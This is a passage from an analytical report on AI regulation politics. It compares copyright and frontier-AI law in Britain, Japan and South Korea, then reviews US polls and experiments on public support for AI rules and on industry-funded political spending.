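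Slaughter and May attribute a "backlash" to the government's stated preference for the opt-out. The word is fair if that preference counts as promotion, since the creative industries did react to it. But they were reacting to a plan that would have let other companies use their property for free. They attacked only one of its 50 recommendations, the one on data mining. The law did not change, because the government failed to loosen it and campaigners failed to add a duty of disclosure.

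### The frontier law that never arrived

Labour had also promised stricter rules in its 2024 election manifesto, including binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said Labour would turn the voluntary codes into law and require frontier developers to release their safety data, as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. But when King Charles announced 37 planned bills in May 2026, he mentioned no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

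Pressure for a law grew that fall, as AI agents hacked government systems in several countries. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then cited copyright law as a reason for not passing a new safety law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. His government had tried to loosen that same law. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can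 legally train on licensed material, and one that uses other material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably not a criminal charge. Copyright law also doesn't make a model trained in California safe for people in Britain.

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protections. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), pointed out that the government could not demand access to a model before its release, require companies to report incidents, or stop a dangerous model from being sold. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

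Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, agreed that the danger was serious, warning on November 30 of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wanted the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". It would commit countries to keep AI under human control, tell the public about risks, let independent experts check developers' work and keep AI away from criminals. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI but did not announce a domestic law on frontier models.

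Less than a week later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier AI. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from foreign models, and that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China anyway, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds spoke after a week of warnings about AI from Burnham and the foreign intelligence service, MI6 (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

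Reynolds's worry has some basis. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier law when those delays occurred. If the EU's stricter rules, which include privacy and competition laws as well as the AI Act, caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they affected about four releases in every hundred. A narrow British testing law might therefore cause only a few delays, though even a few could matter if they involved models that Britain needed for its cyber defenses.

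The government has also been seeking some powers of this kind less visibly, through an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that it proposed on October 19. Smith argues that the amendment could make a developer a critical supplier if an energy company or data center used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions, wherever it was based. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way for the government to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith opposes the amendment and may be describing its widest possible use. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

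Musicians and publishers could identify income they might lose from the copyright change. A law on frontier models would give nearly everyone a little protection, but few people belong to an organization that would suffer a definite loss without it. This may be why the government suffered more political damage from pursuing the copyright plan than from dropping its promise on frontier models. But in both cases ministers eventually left existing law unchanged, which is usually the easiest choice for a government with other priorities.

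### Japan's early exception

Japan changed its copyright law in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. Since January 2019, the law has let people use a copyrighted work without permission if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Reading a novel for pleasure qualifies as enjoyment, but having a computer count its words or learn from them does not. The exception covers commercial AI training and has no opt-out. Its main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

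The 2018 change provoked little protest because few artists foresaw software that would compete with them. Serious opposition began after image generators appeared in 2022. Illustrators complained that anyone could train a model to imitate their work. In August 2023, associations of newspaper, magazine and book publishers and of photographers issued a joint statement warning that the law did not protect them well enough. They wanted developers to ask permission, and feared that AI products would take their readers and customers.

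The government responded with guidance instead of changing the law. The Agency for Cultural Affairs published a draft on AI and copyright in early 2024 and received nearly 25,000 public comments. In the final version that March, the agency explained that the exception does not cover training a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, or copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. But it confirmed that copyright does not protect an artist's style, which was many illustrators' main concern. The guidance is not binding, so courts will have to decide where the limits are.

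In 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which set up a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The government said it wanted to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. Under the act, companies must try to cooperate with official policy, and the government can investigate when AI violates people's rights and advise the company responsible. The act sets no penalties, although other laws still apply to what people do with AI.

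Publishers and animation studios have since relied on public complaints and the courts. In August 2025 the newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued the AI search company Perplexity. That October, after users had posted many imitations of famous anime characters online, a trade group representing Japanese studios and publishers asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train the video generator Sora 2. The Japanese government also asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, defending a valuable export industry while keeping the copyright exception that other developers use.

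### South Korea's promotion with fines

South Korea's government hopes to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is meant to help achieve this. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the bodies the law establishes, including a national committee chaired by the president, a policy center to develop the industry and an institute for safety research.

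Unlike Japan's law, the act also imposes binding duties on companies. They must ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare and nuclear safety, and clearly label products that use generative or high-impact AI, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties. These will probably affect only a few of the most advanced systems, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. Large foreign companies, such as those with total yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million), must appoint a representative in the country, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

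The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,400. For a company that just meets the trillion-won threshold, that is 0.003 percent of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent. Companies can also be fined for refusing an inspection or ignoring an order to correct a problem. The inspections and orders may worry a large company more than the fines, since an order can force it to change a product.

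Start-ups complained that the act's language was vague and that complying might hold them back. In a survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, only about 2 percent of AI start-ups had a compliance plan ready shortly before the act took effect. This was partly due to government delays. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, points out that officials had not released important decrees and guidelines in advance. Companies in the EU had a similar problem with late technical standards.

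Civil society groups thought the act was too weak. Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea’s ‘world-first’ AI law* (2026) reports that they wanted more protection, particularly against AI-generated pornography and images of child sexual abuse. The lawyers' association Minbyun and other groups also objected to the act's treatment of "users", which mainly means organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and banks. The act gives much less protection to the patients and loan applicants affected by the AI's decisions.

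The start-ups got more of what they wanted. The science ministry gave companies at least a year before it would impose fines, and postponed investigations except in exceptional cases. Firstpost's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reports that President Lee Jae Myung urged officials to listen to industry, and that officials were considering a longer grace period if conditions justified it. In Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026), lawyers describe the ministry's approach as "minimal enforcement". The grace period gave the start-ups time to prepare but did not remove their duties. It also makes the act's first year a poor guide to how strict the act will be.

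### Whether optimism explains the rules

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

| | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2021) | General AI law by December 2026 | Fines under that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 62% | In force since January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, postponed |
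| Japan | 42% | Passed in 2025 | None |
| Britain | 38% | None | — |

The Pew Research Center found the same order in 2025 with a different question. About four in ten Britons were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with just under three in ten Japanese and about one in six South Koreans.

The promotion of the mid-2020s cannot have created a difference that already existed in 2021, but earlier promotion might have contributed to it. In March 2016, days after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, South Korea's government announced a plan to invest 1 trillion won in AI. Optimism may also have encouraged politicians to promote AI, since promising to lead the world in a technology is safer when most voters like it. Promotion and optimism could therefore have increased each other for years, and two surveys cannot separate these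 effects.

South Korea has the most demanding general AI law of the three countries and Britain has none, even though South Korea is the most optimistic about AI and Britain the least. Optimism therefore does not lead directly to light rules. According to Yoo, the EU's AI Act partly inspired South Korean legislators, which explains part of the difference. Voters who like AI may also accept a law that politicians present as a way to make the industry trusted. Optimism is more consistent with the law's low fines and grace period, but the start-ups' lobbying alone could explain both.

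An AI project also suffered a setback in South Korea, despite optimism about the technology. The government introduced AI textbooks in schools in March 2025 over the objections of teachers' unions and many parents. Lee's party, which had opposed the program, then won the presidency, and in August the National Assembly removed the books' status as official textbooks. The teachers, like the British musicians, also had an organization and a specific complaint.

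Those are two of the conditions under which Meyer and Staggenborg would expect a countermovement, but Japan's publishers also met them by 2023 and still did not change the law. The Japanese government received nearly 25,000 comments on its draft guidance, more than twice as many as the British consultation received. The outcomes probably differed because of the law already in force when generative AI arrived. British creators only had to persuade their government to leave the law unchanged, while Japanese creators had to persuade theirs to remove a right that AI developers had held since 2019.

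## What polls and experiments show about pro-AI messages

South Koreans liked AI well before their government's latest promotion of it, and Americans had grown wary of AI before the industry's largest campaigns. Most Americans now want the government to regulate AI. It is much harder to establish how the campaigns affected opinion. Researchers have tested how people react to claims about AI's benefits and dangers, but none of the experiments described here tests the industry's main political argument, that strict rules would reduce those benefits or let China take the lead.

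### When opinion turned

In 2018, 41 percent of Americans supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it, according to a survey cited in *Support for AI Development* (2024). In the paper's own weekly surveys from 2020 through 2022, which used a similar question, average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

People can support a technology's development and still worry about it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The table shows Pew's results, a March 2026 NBC News poll, and figures from Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*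 (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | 38% more concerned than excited |
| August 2023 | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited |
| September 2023 | YouGov | 57% wanted more regulation of the AI industry |
| August 2024 | Pew | 51% more concerned than excited |
| September 2024 | YouGov | 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry |
| April 2025 | Noble Predictive Insights | 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI |
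| June 2025 | Pew | 50% more concerned than excited |
| December 2025 | Navigator Research | Support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points |
| March 2026 | NBC News | 26% had a positive view of AI, 46% a negative one |
| September 2026 | Rasmussen | Nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation |
| October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% said AI was developing too fast |

The largest change in Pew's series came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. Neither Andreessen's manifesto nor Leading the Future can have caused it, because the manifesto was published that October and Leading the Future did not exist for another two years. Pew's figure barely moved after August 2023. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviewed earlier research and also found that concern consistently outweighed excitement, though many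 people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one.

The 15-point increase YouGov found is harder to interpret. It came in the year of the manifesto and the fight over California's SB 1047, so promotion could have contributed. But AI products were also spreading quickly, and YouGov surveyed the whole country, most of which had no such fight. Europeans also wanted strict rules at about the same time, without an American campaign to provoke them. In surveys published in December 2024, 62.2 percent of Germans and 63.5 percent of Spaniards supported "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research, according to *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*.

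It is less clear what has happened since the super PACs began work in August 2025, because no question in the table was asked both before and after that date. NBC's result is clearly negative, but it comes from a single poll. Polls on the pace of AI can also mislead if read as a trend. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters in mid-September 2026 said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of Americans said so. The two polls surveyed different groups of people, so the gap is not evidence of a 14-point rise in three weeks. Even a real rise in 2026 might have come from the AI agent hacks or the spread of data centers rather than from the super PACs' work.

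### A popular demand that few voters put first

Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos finding from October that most voters wanted new AI regulations. But very few considered AI the country's main problem. Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) include the same question, in which voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list of 16.

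| Share choosing it first or second | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 46% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 29% | 29% |
| Jobs and the economy | 23% | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3% | 4% |

Only 1 percent put AI first in either month. Just before the November election, AP-NORC still found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

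These rankings may understate AI's political importance, because a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would probably choose "cost of living". Still, the rankings help explain how Congress could go so long without passing a law that most voters said they wanted. In Culpepper's terms, AI regulation had broad support but low salience, which usually favors organized business.

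### What people who want regulation have in common

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to examine support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems. People who thought AI was risky, or who trusted the government, were more likely to support both kinds of measure, while people who trusted AI companies or the technology were less likely to.

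The survey's correlation between trust in AI companies and views on regulation does not establish that a campaign to build trust would reduce demand for regulation. People who dislike government intervention in general may both trust companies and oppose rules, in which case advertising that made a company better liked would not change anyone's view of the law. Some people may also oppose regulation first and then become more willing to trust companies.

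The correlation with trust may not be general either. A seven-country survey in December 2025 found no significant relationship between support for regulating AI and trust in technology companies or the government. But the question was only whether AI "requires regulation", and people may need more trust in a government to support a ban than to support regulation in general.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others, to study attitudes toward AI rules in the EU. People's judgment of whether existing EU regulation was adequate was among the best predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements. Those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity also judged policies by their content rather than simply opposing them. This evidence is also correlational, but if the links are causal, a company might gain more by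 convincing people that current law is sufficient than that AI is wonderful.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

The seven-country survey also contained an experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). Lundgren and Tallberg recruited 14,239 adults through online panels. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs on the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare.

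Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. In what is called a conjoint experiment, the researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

People chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation. That figure understates their preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. In the other 57 percent, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so roughly 60 percent chose safety and 40 percent chose innovation. Who wrote the rules and where they applied mattered only about a quarter as much as the aim.

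| | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Preferred aim | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not clear | Government | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | Not clear |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
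| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | Not clear | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | Not clear | International |

Support for regulation was highest in China, but respondents there favored safety over innovation by too small a margin to rule out chance. So a public can want rules that both regulate AI and promote the industry, which are roughly the aims of South Korea's law.

The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Left-right ideology made no difference. People with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, legislators who mix mainly with such people may underestimate how much their voters want safety rules.

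About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed. The wording is a bigger concern, because the safety option mentioned "AI harms" as if they were certain, while the innovation option mentioned nothing as attractive as a new medicine or a higher wage. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by first giving everyone a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks. Since everyone read the same description, the experiment cannot show whether a more optimistic one would have changed their choices.

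Some argue that the American approach to AI regulation, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, is the least consistent with public preferences and may face greater resistance. That is plausible, but a policy can conflict with public opinion for years if few people base their vote on it.

### What messages have changed

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its potential benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and the headlines about catastrophe did not make them worry less about immediate harms. The results do not support the argument, often made by critics of AI safety advocacy, that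 talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased algorithms. This is encouraging for alliances between people concerned about extinction and people concerned about immediate harms, like the one at the 2026 march in London, but the experiments mainly measured what worried people, not which laws they wanted.

Warnings about job losses may affect views on regulation more directly. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. AI executives who predict mass unemployment may therefore be adding to that support, but we can't infer from this result how the general public would react.

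A third experiment separated people's views on regulation from their own use of AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, 482 people received information suggesting that AI could erode students' skills, and 511 did not. Both groups initially believed that AI improved quantitative skills, but after receiving the information, the first group believed on average that AI weakened them. The groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person who read the information was more pessimistic than about two-thirds of those who did not.

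Demand for AI tools hardly changed, but support for collective restrictions rose. A likely reason is competition between children. A parent who thinks AI weakens students' skills may still buy it so that their own child doesn't fall behind, while preferring a rule that stops everyone from using it. This is a problem for the idea that satisfied or dependent users will protect a company from regulation. Uber's riders mostly gained when other people used it too, since more riders attracted more drivers, whereas users of an AI tutor may feel they have to keep using it because others do.

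The result may not apply in reverse, because people might ignore good news about AI more readily than bad news, or treat it as advertising. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* randomly assigned people to scenarios about the benefits and risks of generative AI, but it studied acceptance of the technology, and the parents' experiment shows that willingness to use AI and support for restricting it can change separately.

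*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a weaker design. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after they heard about the danger of extinction. The audience had chosen to hear the argument, so any change in their views is a poor guide to how an unwilling viewer would react to an advertisement.

The rival polls on SB 1047 come closer to testing the industry's real message. The one that described the bill almost entirely in its opponents' words found far less support. But different firms ran the polls, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. People also answered immediately after reading the arguments, so the polls don't show whether the effect lasts.

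None of these experiments directly tests techno-optimist advocacy. A direct test would show a real industry advertisement to randomly chosen people and then ask everyone about a specific law. If 60 percent of those who didn't see the advertisement supported the law, 54 percent support among those who did would mean it worked, 66 percent would mean it caused a backlash, and 60 percent would mean it had no effect, even if most viewers said they found it annoying. Researchers would also need to ask again some weeks later, and to test praise for AI separately from warnings about China, since one might work and the other fail.

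### Knowing who paid

Politico surveyed Americans in April 2026 about the groups spending on the midterm elections, using the polling firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name). BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that 2,035 adults took part. In hypothetical contests, they were less likely to support candidates backed by groups that wanted looser AI regulation than candidates backed by groups that wanted tighter rules or by groups that promoted climate policy.

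Politico thought this skepticism "could turn into voter backlash" if Americans became fed up with the spending. In its headline, as listed in Opinion Today's *Topline* (2026), it described the groups' agendas only as ones "voters don’t fully support", which is closer to the evidence. People seem to have preferred candidates whose backers agreed with them about policy, which is different from punishing a candidate for taking an industry's money. The Public First network also got much of its money from the AI industry, but a description of its goals would probably have helped its candidates.

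General distrust of political money could still matter. In the same poll, 41 percent said special interest groups had too much influence, 23 percent said the balance was right and 12 percent said they had too little. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money was less popular than money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. The comparison doesn't show how many people would change their vote because of either kind of money.

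An experiment on a different kind of label gives some reason for doubt. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured people's support for policies before and after they read a persuasive message. The researchers randomly told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The message was no less persuasive when people were told an AI had written it. The researchers had planned for 1,500 participants, enough to give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference on a 100-point scale, so they would probably have noticed a large effect.

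A corporate sponsor might matter more than an AI label, because a company that pays for an advertisement against regulation has an obvious interest in the outcome, whereas an AI that writes about a policy usually does not. Naming a source can even backfire, as mentioning British regulators did in Monsanto's focus groups. The experiment on AI labels therefore does not show how voters would respond to a line reading "paid for by OpenAI's president".

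### Why elections differ from hypothetical contests

A survey question about a candidate's backers tells every respondent something that few voters know. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for the congressional candidate Chris Gober by American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI. A viewer who wanted strict AI rules would have found little in it to object to.

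The real groups are also harder to tell apart than the imaginary ones. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both networks support some guardrails, and their positions overlap on protecting children online. A voter who learned that a group wanted "a national framework with strong guardrails" might not realize that this was the group that wanted looser regulation.

People asked about an imaginary candidate know only a few facts about that person, so they give each one great weight. In a real election they usually also know the candidate's party, which decides most votes. In a November 2025 poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group opposed to pre-emption, 61 percent of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who voted to stop states from regulating AI. "Less likely" can mean anything from slight disappointment to a changed vote, and many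 of these voters would surely still have chosen that Democrat over a Republican.

The effect could be much smaller in practice. Suppose a candidate has 50 percent support, a fifth of those supporters learn that an AI super PAC is helping, and a tenth of those switch to the opponent. The candidate loses 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point. If the super PAC's advertisements win over more than 1 percent of voters, the candidate still gains support overall, even if most survey respondents disapprove of the money.

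One percentage point can decide a close race. Opponents can also make more voters aware of the money, as Alex Bores did in Manhattan, and may persuade them that it reflects on the candidate's character. But Leading the Future's many wins in easy primaries suggest that voters' stated dislike of the money was rarely enough to defeat a candidate who was already ahead.
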